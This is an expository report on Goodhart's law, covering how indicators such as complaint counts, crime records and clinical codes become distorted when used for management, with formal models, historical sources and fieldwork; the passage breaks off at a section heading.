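# How indicators recorded for operational management become distorted by their own use

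## What operational indicators are and how their use can change them

Organisations keep records as part of their daily work. A nurse notes when a patient arrived, a police officer files a crime report, a call handler opens a ticket, and a server logs each use of its software (AI developers keep logs of this last kind on their models in use). Each such entry is an *operational record*. A count or other summary of these entries becomes an *indicator* when people read it as a sign of how something is going. Examples are the median wait, the month's burglaries, and the share of software sessions that end in an error. An indicator has *stakes* if rewards or penalties depend on its value. The people who make the records, who are best placed to change the number, then have a reason to care about it.

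When an indicator is used to manage operations, it tends to become a worse measure of what it stood for. Economists, psychologists, anthropologists and statisticians have all described this effect, usually under the name of Goodhart's law. Cheating can cause it, but it can also happen when every entry is true and everyone means well.

A *recording rule* sets out what staff enter about an event, when they enter it, and in which category. If a caller angrily asks where her parcel is, for example, someone has to decide whether to record a complaint or an enquiry, and the count depends on that decision. The French statistician Alain Desrosières (2012) argues in *Est-il bon, est-il méchant?* that quantification has two steps. People first agree on conventions about what to treat as equivalent, and then measure by applying them. Users of the resulting number tend to forget that it depends on these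 conventions.

People can agree on how to count something and still disagree about what a change in the count means. Desrosières gives the example of two French forces responsible for road safety, the police and the gendarmerie, which both chose the share of drivers' alcohol tests that came out positive as an indicator. The police wanted the share to rise, while the gendarmerie wanted it to fall. Both choices make sense, because a rising share can mean that officers are picking the right cars to stop, and a falling share can mean that fewer people are driving drunk.

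### One record, three uses

When a customer phones in a complaint, staff record it primarily so that they can deal with it. They need a name, an order number and a short description of what went wrong. If any of these is wrong or missing, the customer rings again, so such errors come to light without anyone checking for them.

Managers use the same entry to manage the workers. They want to know how many complaints each shift took and closed, so the entries must be comparable between people who may have different recording habits. Finally, the company uses its entries to describe the world to outsiders, such as a regulator, a newspaper, or a researcher who downloads the series ten years later. These readers never see the desk, and they need the categories to stay the same over time, which nobody on the desk has any particular reason to ensure.

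An entry can be good enough for one use and misleading for another even before anything is at stake. Accountants have long dealt with this. A firm can value the same asset at its original cost, its sale price, or the income it will bring in. Desrosières links the first method to managers, who spread the cost over several years, the second to creditors, and the third to investors. Behn (2003), in *Why Measure Performance?*, asks what public agencies should do with their measurements and notes that commentators offer a variety of purposes. The distortion this report examines begins when managing workers starts to govern how they record entries that other uses also depend on.

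### The complaints desk

Take an invented company whose complaints desk logs 100 complaints a month. Management tells the desk to get the figure below 80. Suppose that something goes wrong for 200 customers each month, that half of them complain, and that the desk logs all of these as complaints. Then

recorded complaints = customers with a problem × share who complain × share of complaints that staff log as complaints

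which comes to 200 × 0.5 × 1 = 100. Staff can bring the total down through any of the three factors.

They might discover that one faulty hinge causes much of the trouble and persuade the factory to replace it. If problems fall to 156, the log shows 156 × 0.5 × 1 = 78. They might instead replace the phone number on the website with a nine-page form. The same 200 customers still have problems, but only 39% go on to report them, so the log again shows 78. Or they might keep talking to 100 unhappy callers a month but record 22 of them as "enquiries", which also gives 78. A manager who sees only the monthly total cannot tell these cases apart and will praise the desk in all three.

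Replacing the hinge is *real improvement*, in which the number falls because what it measures has fallen. Entering complaints as enquiries is *misrecording*, a change in what staff enter without a matching change in what happened. Misrecording covers omission, reclassification and false entry. The nine-page form counts as a kind of omission, since customers have the same troubles as before but the entries are missing. It fits the category awkwardly, though, because the missing customers never made a call, so an inspector who compared every entry with a recording of the call would find no fault.

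Misrecording can also happen without anyone breaking a rule. Desrosières opens his article with a passage from the journalist Florence Aubenas, in which an adviser at the French employment agency explains how the unemployment figures come down. The agency summons some category of jobseekers to a meeting. Some will miss it without an excuse, and the agency strikes them off. They can register again afterwards, but the count has dropped, if only for a few days. This is one adviser's account, and it includes no estimate of how many people the agency removed this way. It does show how staff can follow the rules and still lower the unemployment figure without changing the number of people out of work.

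Suppose that, in the version with the hinge, the desk also rings elderly customers to help them set up what they have bought, and nobody counts these calls. Staff stop making them to find time for the hinge. Complaints fall to 78 and every entry is correct, but some customers leave the product in its box. This is *effort diversion*, in which staff move effort from uncounted work to counted work while the count stays accurate. Whether the company is better or worse off depends on how much the calls were worth, which nobody can learn from the complaints log, however carefully staff keep it.

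Rules introduced in 1993 required British local authorities to publish 152 indicators of their output. The indicator for helping elderly people with their meals was the number of home helps. Some of those people might have preferred a freezer and a microwave, but an authority could raise its score only by supplying more home helps. *The Tyranny of Transparency* (Strathern, 2000) takes this example from the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas, who offered it as an illustration of the absurd and gave no figures on how many authorities acted on this incentive.

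Real improvement, misrecording and effort diversion are all responses to the target. A fourth kind of change can occur without a target or incentive, when managers pay more attention to one place than another. Suppose a company has two branches, each with 100 customers who have a problem each month, and half of them complain. One month, by chance, branch A logs 56 complaints and branch B logs 44. Wanting to help, the manager posts an employee at A to ask customers whether everything was all right. The share of A's unhappy customers who complain rises from 50% to 70%. Next month A logs 70 complaints and B logs 50. A now looks like a branch with a serious problem, which seems to justify the employee, but its service has not changed. The manager sent the employee to A because of the recorded complaints, and the employee's questions led to more complaints being recorded. *Perversity in public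 service performance measurement* (2005) makes the wider point that measurement can have dysfunctional consequences even when people act with the best of intentions.

### Where the idea comes from

V. F. Ridgway described the general problem in a 1956 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. In a passage reproduced in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*, he called quantitative measures of performance "undoubtedly useful" but objected to people relying on them without knowing their side effects. According to a summary by James Martin, an emeritus professor at the University of South Florida, Ridgway discussed cases in which single measures, sets of several measures and composite scores had each harmed the performance of the organisation as a whole. His most quoted point, as Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* reports it, is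 that staff are likely to read even a measure meant purely for information as a definition of what matters in their job. On that view, staff can begin diverting effort towards a measure before any reward or penalty depends on it.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was making a narrower point about monetary policy. Around 1970 he had found a stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. His memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), recalls that the Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending. Banks then competed for deposits by offering much better interest rates, and broad money grew rapidly. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down for broad money, though it held for narrow money. Other countries had similar trouble in 1972–74, and the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the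 measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart joked that a statistical regularity, in the wording that Goodhart (2006) uses, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

This case is very different from the complaints desk. Nobody misrecorded anything, since the deposits existed, and Britain did not even publish monetary targets until 1976. An inference from one quantity to another failed after a policy based partly on that inference changed how banks behaved. In *Goodhart's law*, a first-person account that a central-banking blog posted in 2018, Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. He says that it contains the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour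 when the policy that governs them changes. He adds a point that Lucas's argument leaves out, which is that authorities who have set a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may ignore manipulation when they notice it. The same may be true of the manager of the complaints desk, who probably reports to a manager too.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell brought the idea closer to administrative work. *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), first presented at a conference in Hungary in 1974, argues that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the process it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's because it allows for damage to the work even when the number remains correct. In Campbell's example of an employment office, interviews became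 quick and useless when managers rated interviewers by the number of cases they handled. Rating them by the number of people they placed in jobs led them to concentrate on the easiest clients.

Campbell's evidence was, as he said, "predominantly anecdotal". It included Soviet factories, police clearance rates and an experiment in Texarkana in which teaching contractors whose pay depended on test scores taught pupils the answers to the test. The most suggestive case is from Chicago, where people trusted the census but not the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while little had depended on the census until recently. But a vote and a census differ in other ways too, and a single comparison cannot show which difference matters.

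The best-known version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came two decades later in Strathern (1997), *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, places the sentence in a discussion of examination performance. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, a chapter that Strathern cites, had already given the law in nearly the same form. The new wording is shorter and makes a much broader claim, because it omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more". It doesn't allow for a measure that gets only somewhat worse when it becomes a target, or for one that remains good.

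Desrosières doubted that one can separate measurement from its uses, since the conventions that precede it already serve some purpose. Goodhart and Campbell, by contrast, start from a measure that worked until people put it to use. Desrosières used the term *retroaction* (*Retroaction*, 2015) for the way indicators affect the people they describe, who may, for instance, think of the indicator as they fill in the forms used to compute it. He complained that economists who call this effect a "bias" treat it as an obstacle to finding the true value, and so never study it for its own sake.

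If the number of complaints depends on a rule about what counts as a complaint, then staff can "misrecord" complaints only relative to some rule. That seems right, and the term still has a meaning here. The desk had a working rule before the target was introduced, and the target changed how staff applied it, while the hinges kept breaking at the same rate.

None of these authors shows that every indicator fails once people use it. Ridgway thought measures useful, and Goodhart generalised from a few disturbed years. Campbell wanted researchers to study the census and the American cost-of-living index because these seemed relatively immune to distortion, though the index was regularly used for political decisions. How much accuracy an indicator loses, how fast, and under what stakes are empirical questions.

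### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose the complaints log has fallen from 100 to 78 and someone wants to know why. They can use a formal model to work out what mixture of honest work and relabelling would result if staff weighed the effort of fixing hinges against the risk of being caught recording complaints as enquiries. The result is sometimes surprising, but the model cannot show that real staff fit its assumptions or supply the numbers.

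A fieldworker who sits beside the desk for three months can watch how staff record callers as enquiries and hear their reasons, which may have nothing to do with the target. However, she sees only one desk, where she has been given access and the staff know she is there.

Auditors can draw an *audit sample*, a random set of cases that someone with no stake in the result checks against better evidence, here the call recordings. This yields an error rate, which fieldwork rarely provides, but the rate covers only people who got through and excludes the customers who gave up on page four of the form. A public inquiry can question witnesses and demand documents, but inquiries tend to follow scandals, so the places they examine are a poor guide to the rest.

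With several years of monthly totals from many desks, a statistician can look for *bunching*, an excess of values just on the favourable side of the threshold. If 78 and 79 appear far more often than 80 and 81, the threshold is affecting the records. The statistician cannot tell from this pattern alone whether staff relabelled the last few complaints of the month or worked late to prevent them.

An experiment can assign the target to a randomly chosen half of the company's branches, so that any difference in recorded complaints beyond chance is caused by the target. To find out whether customers also had fewer problems, the experimenters need an *independent measure*, such as a customer survey run by people with no stake in the result. A three-month trial provides little evidence of what staff will have learned to do by the third year.

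## What formal models predict

Formal models isolate the different ways an indicator can go wrong. Two of the four models below include people who respond to a reward, but the indicator also misleads in the two that don't.

### Effort on counted and uncounted work

Employers tie pay to results because they cannot watch effort directly. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when a job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. In their model, a worker who dislikes risk chooses how much effort to put into each part. Her pay rises linearly with the measured result, which depends partly on luck.

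A small version fits the complaints desk. A worker spends *a* hours a day on the faulty hinge, which lowers the complaint count, and *b* hours ringing elderly customers, which nobody counts. She takes one unit of satisfaction from an hour of either, because she likes doing her job properly. An hour on the hinge also earns her β, the stakes. Against this she sets her tiredness, so she chooses *a* and *b* to make the following as large as possible:

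(1 + β)a + b − (a² + ab + b²)/3

She adds time to each task until another minute would tire her by more than it gives her. That yields two conditions, 2a + b = 3 + 3β and a + 2b = 3, and solving them gives

a = 1 + 2β and b = 1 − β

Without stakes, she spends an hour on each task. At β = 0.5 she spends two hours on the hinge and half an hour on calls, and at β = 1 she spends three hours on the hinge and makes no calls. The calls are as rewarding as before, but she drops them because the *ab* term makes an hour on one task more tiring the longer she has spent on the other. Without that term, she would spend the same amount of time on calls whatever the stakes.

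How strong should the stakes be? Let an hour on the hinge be worth *p* to the company and an hour of calls *q*. Add these gains to the worker's satisfaction, subtract her tiredness and the burden of an uncertain wage, and treat pay itself as a transfer between the two sides. The total is greatest at

β = (2p − q) / (2 + rσ²)

where *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance that luck adds to the count. If both tasks are worth 1 and luck plays no part, the best value is 0.5, and at β = 1 the company and the worker together are no better off than with no stakes at all. A noisier count (rσ² = 2) halves the best value to 0.25. If calls are worth twice as much as work on the hinge, the best value is zero however precise the count is.

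In Holmström and Milgrom's best-known case, the worker cares only about her total hours and will do some work without any reward. If she then receives even a tiny payment for the measured task, she moves all her time to it from the unmeasured one. An employer who needs both tasks therefore does best with a fixed wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Holmström and Milgrom offered this as a reason why so many jobs have no performance pay, and discussed teachers whose pay might depend on test scores.

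In George Baker's model (*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, 1992), the worker knows things the employer does not. An employee at a complaints desk might know that on some days an hour's work will clear ten complaints about parcels that would have arrived anyway, while on others it will uncover one plug that gives off sparks. If pay depends on the number of complaints cleared, the employee works hardest on the parcel days. Baker showed that the right strength of incentive depends on whether *extra effort* moves the measure and the goal together. An ordinary correlation between the two is a poor guide to this, because a bad batch of goods can raise both complaints and customers' troubles, and the manager cannot infer from that what an hour of work does to either.

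Both models describe effort diversion. Misrecording can be included as another task that lowers the count but has no value, so attaching stakes to the count rewards it too. How much staff misrecord depends on how easy it is and how likely they are to be caught, and neither paper gives figures for these. The formula for the best stakes is also difficult to use in practice, because the manager must know *q*, the value of the work that nobody measures.

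### Differences in the ability to raise the number

If every branch inflated its figures by the same amount, a manager could still tell which branch was best. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) study people who differ in both their "natural action", which is what they would do if nobody reacted to it, and their "gaming ability", which is how easily they can push the observed action higher. As the incentive to look good grows, observers learn more about people's gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

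In Frankel and Kartik (2019), *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the same economists use a linear form, in which each person raises the observed action by an amount proportional to both her gaming ability and the sensitivity of the reward. With random noise added, a simple version for an indicator *m* is

m = θ + βk + ε

Here θ is true quality, β the stakes, *k* the ability (or willingness) to raise the indicator, and ε noise. If θ, *k* and ε are independent, the share of the variance in *m* that comes from true quality is

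Var(θ) / (Var(θ) + β²Var(k) + Var(ε))

The table below assumes variances of 1 for quality, 1 for gaming ability and 0.25 for noise. Its last column also assumes normal distributions, and gives the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen branches is the better one.

| Stakes (β) | Share due to quality | Share due to gaming ability | Share due to noise | Higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
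| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 64% |

The variance from gaming grows with the square of the stakes, β, so the damage accelerates at first. Doubling β from 1 to 2 quadruples that variance. At β = 2, the indicator has lost most of its advantage over a coin toss, which would pick the better branch half the time.

Suppose instead that *k* equals 1 for every branch. Raising β from 0 to 1 then adds one point to every score, so the ranking stays the same and quality still accounts for 0.80 of the variance. But this year's average will be higher than last year's by one standard deviation of quality, even though quality has not changed. Uniform gaming distorts *levels* and trends, whereas unequal gaming also distorts *rankings*. Under uniform gaming, a regulator can still use the scores to choose which five hospitals to inspect, but a minister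 cannot use them to show that waits have fallen.

Frankel and Kartik point out that in some standard models of signalling, where people in effect differ along only one dimension, the observer loses no information when people exaggerate. Everyone overstates, everyone knows it, and the observer discounts accordingly. If people also differ in their ability to game the measure, the observer loses information by not knowing how much to discount for each person.

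Publication can have the same effect as a bigger bonus. Frankel and Kartik find that when more observers can see people's actions, those who were already watching can learn less from them. If a newspaper starts to rank the company's branches by complaints, branch staff have a new reason to record fewer of them, and the log becomes less useful to the manager who runs the desk with it. Rewarding accuracy does not fully prevent this distortion. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) analyse reports that earn a payment for accuracy and also affect whether the reporter gets an approval she wants. They find that under the approval rule that is best for the person deciding, the reporter can do better by misreporting.

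The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption that θ and *k* are independent, which may well be false. Good schools might also be good at preparing pupils for tests. With a correlation of 0.9 between quality and gaming ability, the share of variance in *m* that quality can account for *rises* from 0.80 to 0.89 as β goes from 0 to 1, because gaming now amplifies the true differences and noise matters less. Any correlation above about 0.72 produces a rise.

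Higher stakes do not make every indicator less informative. *Stakes and Signals*, a working paper on standardised testing in Brazil, uses a natural experiment in which similar students took the same test either as a low-stakes school accountability exam or as a high-stakes admission exam for leading universities. The score gap between high- and low-income students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which fits the idea that wealthier students prepared for it. Yet the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at college. The simple version of the model, with independent traits, predicts the opposite. One explanation is that the traits are correlated. Another is that preparing for an exam teaches students something, whereas Frankel and Kartik treat manipulation as pure gaming that produces nothing of value.

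### Choosing the highest scores

High scores can mislead even if nobody responds to the stakes. Suppose half of a company's branches are good (quality 1) and half are poor (quality 0), and each branch's score is its quality plus an error. Head office wants to copy whatever the top-scoring branch is doing. The probability that a branch with a very high score is good depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

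| Distribution of the error | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom (power-law tail) | 75% | 71% | 60% |
| Normal, with twice the spread in poor branches | 67% | 14% | under 0.1% |

A good branch needs an error of 3 to score 4, and a poor branch needs an error of 4. Under the normal distribution, an error of 3 is 33 times as likely as an error of 4, so a good branch is a much better explanation for the score. Under the power-law tail, an error of 3 is only 2.5 times as likely. A score of 10 requires an error of 9 or 10, and under the power-law tail both are very rare and almost equally likely, so the score is weak evidence of whether the branch is good.

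Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove the general pattern for a goal that has an upper limit and an error that is independent of the goal. As scores become extreme, the expected value of the goal rises to its maximum if errors are normal, but levels off below it if they are Laplace. If errors are heavy-tailed, so that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, the expected value returns to the population average and the selection achieves nothing. The last row of the table drops the assumption of independence. If errors are normal but largest where quality is low, extreme scores come mostly from bad performers, and picking the top scorer can be worse than picking at random. This is a realistic concern for operational records, since a badly run branch may well keep erratic records too.

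Mathematicians have named these outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines them by what happens, as a threshold rises, among the cases whose indicator exceeds it.

| Outcome | What happens above a rising threshold | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The indicator stays positively correlated with the goal, and the average goal approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed error, independent |
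| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the average goal still approaches its maximum | Both light-tailed; they prove it for normal distributions, provided the goal varies more than the error |
| Weak | The average goal stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, heavy-tailed error, independent |
| Strong | The average goal falls to its minimum | Light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large where the goal is low |

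When the goal and the error are both heavy-tailed and independent, the result depends on which tail is thicker. In an earlier paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the effect strong whenever the correlation between score and quality turns negative among top scorers. The power-law row of the branch table is a strong case under that definition, because beyond a certain point higher scores go with lower quality. It is a weak case under Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definition, because quality never falls below the average.

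In the benign case, raising the threshold still selects for higher quality, even though the correlation between score and quality fades among those selected. With the variances used for Frankel and Kartik's model at zero stakes (1 for quality and 0.25 for noise), each point added to a high threshold raises the expected quality of those above it by 0.8. The correlation fades only because they all have nearly the same score, which leaves little to rank them by.

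Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state exact conditions for an independent goal and error. The average goal above the threshold *t* returns to the population average if three things hold:

- the goal has a finite mean;
- the error is "subexponential", which means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it;
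- the chance that the goal exceeds *t*, divided by the chance that the error does, shrinks faster than 1/tᵖ for some *p* greater than 1.

The opposite result, in which the average goal grows without limit, requires the goal to have a finite mean and no upper bound. It also requires the error's tail to thin out so fast that, of the errors above *t*, the fraction that also exceeds *t* + 1 goes to zero as *t* grows.

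These results describe limits, but a manager picks from a finite list. As a rough guide for a bounded goal and a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between indicator and goal in the whole population. The smallest safe selection is then about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normally distributed errors, the corresponding limit at a correlation of 0.99 is less than one in a billion. A correlation of 0.99 is therefore no evidence that the top of a league table is sound, unless one also knows something about the tail of the error distribution.

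Gui and colleagues simulated choosing the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates. When errors followed Student's t distribution with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom, the quality of the chosen candidate rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew, whatever the correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory implies that it must eventually fall. A company that has done well by copying the best-scoring of its 20 branches therefore cannot infer that copying the best-scoring of 2,000 would work equally well. Heavy-tailed errors may not be the usual case, however, since Gui and colleagues found few such failures when they tested real answers produced by AI models and scored by other models.

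None of these papers explains where the error comes from in an organisation. Attaching stakes to an indicator could plausibly change the shape of the error distribution. If most branches round their figures in their own favour and two invent theirs, those two form a heavy tail and will be at the top of the table.

### Attention that follows past records

In the previous section, a manager posted an employee to the branch with more complaints, and the employee's questions brought in still more. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) follows this kind of loop over many rounds when software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols.

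One model uses an urn, a standard device in probability theory. Districts A and B have the same crime rate, and each starts with one recorded crime. Every day an officer visits one district, chosen at random with probability equal to that district's share of all recorded crimes. She is equally likely to find a crime in either district, and she logs any crime she finds. Nobody logs crime in the other district that day.

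If the first crime she finds is in A, the files then show two crimes in A and one in B, so she goes to A with probability 2/3, and the next crime she finds will be in A with probability 2/3. The chance that her first four finds all come from A is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5, or one in five. If she had ignored the files and tossed a fair coin each morning to choose between A and B, the chance would be one in sixteen.

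By the time the files hold 100 crimes, every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. In about half of all runs, one district has at least three times as many recorded crimes as the other. With the daily coin toss, a split this uneven would almost never occur. The share eventually settles at a value decided by early luck, and more data make this wrong answer look more precise without correcting it.

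A longer history reduces the role of luck but preserves any bias already in the records. If the files start at 56 and 44, A's long-run share of the records will probably lie between 46% and 66%, centred on 56%. On average, the gap stays the same as a proportion but grows in absolute terms, from 12 crimes in 100 to about 120 in 1,000, which looks like much stronger evidence of a real difference.

Runaway growth in the *share* requires a true difference between the districts, but a small one is enough. If a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%, Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually receives all the patrols. This can take a very long time, because A's records in this urn grow roughly as B's raised to the power 10/11. If the files start with 100 crimes each, A will still have about 430,000 by the time B has a million. Wider differences concentrate patrols faster.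 Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn with estimated rates of drug use for the two districts of Oakland, California, that had the most past incidents. Allocating patrols in proportion to those rates would have sent 57% of the force to the busier district, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn moved towards sending all of it there.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is present. If the two districts have equal crime and equal reporting, even a modest flow of reports brings the long-run share back to one half. When crime rates differ, the reports reduce the distortion but do not remove it. With the Oakland rates and equal weight on reported and discovered crime, the formula gives the higher-crime district 60% of patrols instead of 57%. These results depend on residents reporting crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues consider doubtful. They also assume that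 patrols do not affect the amount of crime and that officers record everything they find.

Every entry in the urn is true. The fault lies in the crimes that nobody was there to see.

### Testing the predictions

Each of these models concerns a gap between an indicator and something the manager does not see, so testing them usually requires an independent measure, such as a customer survey for the complaints desk.

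Holmström and Milgrom's model implies that staff will make fewer calls to elderly customers once they face consequences for complaints, and that calls will fall most where the same staff handle complaints and make the calls during the same hours. A branch with a separate team for the calls should keep making them. If calls fell equally in both kinds of branch, the fall would need an explanation other than competition for workers' effort.

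Frankel and Kartik's model implies that if branches differ in gaming ability, the correlation between the log and the survey across branches will weaken as stakes rise. If the correlation holds steady while logs improve everywhere and survey results do not change, the gaming is roughly uniform and the rankings are still usable.

Branches selected for having the best logs do worse in the survey than those logs suggest, even before anyone is rewarded or penalized based on the log. This shortfall is only weak evidence of heavy tails, since any error in the log produces it, including normally distributed error. The distinctive sign of heavy tails is that survey results level off or get worse between good logs and the very best. Detecting this takes many branches, because few are at the extreme.

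Researchers could test the urn model by assigning patrols at random for a while. If recorded crime changes with the patrols but a household survey of victims shows no matching change, police attention is producing the difference.

Clerks and constables do not solve equations before they act, so models of calculating agents may not apply to them. Some of the results, however, do not depend on calculation. Selection on extreme scores involves no response from anyone, and the officer in the urn model simply goes where she is sent on the basis of the files. Frankel and Kartik say that their linear response can be read as an assumption about behaviour, whether or not people arrive at it by optimising. It could also come from habit, imitation or a hint from a supervisor, provided it grows with the stakes.

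The objection has more force against the multitask model, which treats the worker's satisfaction in her job as fixed. Suppose that being given a target offends her and cuts that satisfaction from 1 to 0.8 per hour. In the small version of the model above, stakes of 0.1 then leave her time on the hinge at one hour and reduce her time on calls to 0.7 of an hour, so the company has paid for an incentive and got less work.

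Ridgway claims that staff may treat even a purely informational measure as the definition of their job. The multitask model and Frankel and Kartik's model do not account for this, because both predict no distortion when β is zero. A researcher could broaden β to include the wish to look competent in front of colleagues, but she cannot determine the strength of that wish from a pay scheme. If she infers it from the distortion it is supposed to explain, the model will fit any result.

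## Fieldwork on how staff make records

Sociologists who have watched staff at work have found that they leave things out of records and choose their words with a later reader in mind, usually for sensible reasons. Staff do this even where nobody has set them a target. Most of the models in the previous section, by contrast, treat records as accurate, apart from random error, until someone gains by distorting them. Archivists long made a similar assumption, as Trace recounts in *What is Recorded is Never Simply ‘What Happened’* (2002). They held that records are impartial because people make them to get something done, and not for posterity.

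### Writing for a later reader

The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel tried to use the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles to find out how the clinic chose whom to treat. *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (Garfinkel, 2000), the German version of a chapter he wrote with Egon Bittner for a 1967 book, describes the attempt. After a trial with the files, the team decided that it needed sociology graduates to read them. It allowed these coders to infer what the files did not state, but many answers were still missing.

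Garfinkel thought that the clinic had good reasons for its bad records. One was that a clinician who writes a full note gives up time now to help somebody who may, years later, want to know something she cannot predict. Writing down a patient's age takes a second, but properly explaining why the clinic turned someone away takes much longer, and a colleague who needs the explanation can ask for it.

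His other reason was that staff put the folders together to show, if anyone ever asked, that the clinic had dealt properly with each patient. The research team had hoped to read them as an account of what happened, the way a stranger can read a shop's record of instalment payments and see what a customer owes and how the debt came about. An invented example is the note "Seen three times, did not return, letter sent." A researcher learns almost nothing from it about the patient's trouble or why she stopped coming. But it is nearly perfect evidence that the clinic met its obligations, and more detail could only help a critic. Colleagues can fill in the rest because they know the patient and the clinic's routines.

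Ginsberg, a psychologist who takes up Garfinkel's argument, is less forgiving and calls distortions in records "short-sighted adaptations" to the conditions of care. On this view, the reasons for distorting records are good only for a clinician under immediate pressure to see the next patient. Ginsberg wants clinicians to consider the long-term effects of what they write, and payers and accrediting bodies to anticipate the effects of their demands for data.

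Staff at the American welfare office that Zimmerman (1969) describes in *Record-Keeping and the Intake Process in a Public Welfare Agency* worried about who might later read their records. He observed three of the office's eight intake units, following three supervisors, three clerks and 14 caseworkers as they decided who qualified for aid. Receptionists recorded when each applicant arrived and when they assigned her to a caseworker, in case someone later asked how the office had treated her. Some staff suspected Zimmerman of being a state trouble-shooter or an undercover journalist.

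Caseworkers accepted without proof anything an applicant said that ruled her out, but they required a document for most of what she said in her own favour. One man applying for old-age assistance said his birth certificate had burned in the Chicago Fire. He had changed his name at 17, so an old insurance policy in his former name did not help, and a search of army records found nothing. His sister swore to his identity, but the office discounted her statement because she had an interest in the result. It refused him for failing to establish his age. The caseworker believed he was 65 but could have helped him only by falsifying the file.

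So the honestly kept file led to a decision that the caseworker thought was wrong. A count of the elderly poor based on such files would miss people who had lost their papers or changed their names, even if every caseworker followed the rules exactly.

Doubts also tend to disappear from a case as it moves through the office. An unemployed father listed the firms where he had looked for work, and his caseworker phoned them to check. Two had no record of him. The caseworker suggested that the man might have learned there were no openings and left without applying. The supervisor replied that such firms record everyone who comes through the gate. If the office had routinely accepted such explanations, its phone checks would have settled nothing. It also had 30 days to finish a case before it lost state and federal money on it. The outcome of a check goes into the case narrative, where later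 readers treat it as a fact.

### Categories that do not fit

Forms and code lists force a choice that the person filling them in might prefer not to make. The office Zimmerman studied sent applicants to a county clinic to find out whether they could work. A doctor there diagnosed one applicant with "chronic and acute alcoholism" and judged the applicant "fully employable". The caseworker found this ridiculous, but the office's question allowed the doctor only two answers.

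*Caring for the patient, caring for the record* (Swinglehurst and Greenhalgh, 2015) shows how much judgement goes into deciding what to code. In 2007–08 Swinglehurst spent 187 hours observing doctors, nurses and office staff at two British general practices. Staff attach a standard code to each important diagnosis, and anyone who later counts patients with a disease counts the codes. One doctor saw an elderly man whose X-ray had confirmed osteoarthritis in his hands. The doctor typed the diagnosis into the notes but did not code it, saying "he's got a lot of diagnoses already". At the other practice, a doctor came in early to tidy patients' records because he could not stand to see 24 active problems on a screen.

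Leaving out codes to keep the screen readable is reasonable, but it affects the counts. Suppose that 1,000 patients have osteoarthritis and that 400 of them already have long lists of problems. If doctors code the disease for 90% of patients with short lists and 50% of those with long lists, the records contain 540 + 200 = 740 cases. A researcher would underestimate how common the disease is by about a quarter. She would also find that 27% of patients with osteoarthritis have long lists, when the true figure is 40%, and might conclude that they are healthier than they are.

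Office staff at the first practice made the opposite choice. They wanted patients' summaries to be complete, but the doctors told them to include only "significant" problems, so the staff began to classify some minor problems as significant. They argued that the printout a doctor takes on a home visit lists only significant problems, so a patient could suffer if something were missing from it. The staff misrecorded these problems out of concern for the patients.

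A category that suited its original purpose can be wrong for a new one. Doctors at the same practice had given many patients codes for recurrent depression. Software that tracked the practice's performance for a national payment scheme then classed over 200 of these patients as severely mentally ill and due for a special review. One doctor edited the records by hand so that the practice would not lose money over reviews the doctors thought these patients did not need. An outside analyst who saw 200 patients disappear from the count would probably suspect manipulation. The practice did have a financial motive, but if the doctors were right about their patients, the edits made the count more accurate.

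### Notes kept outside the official file

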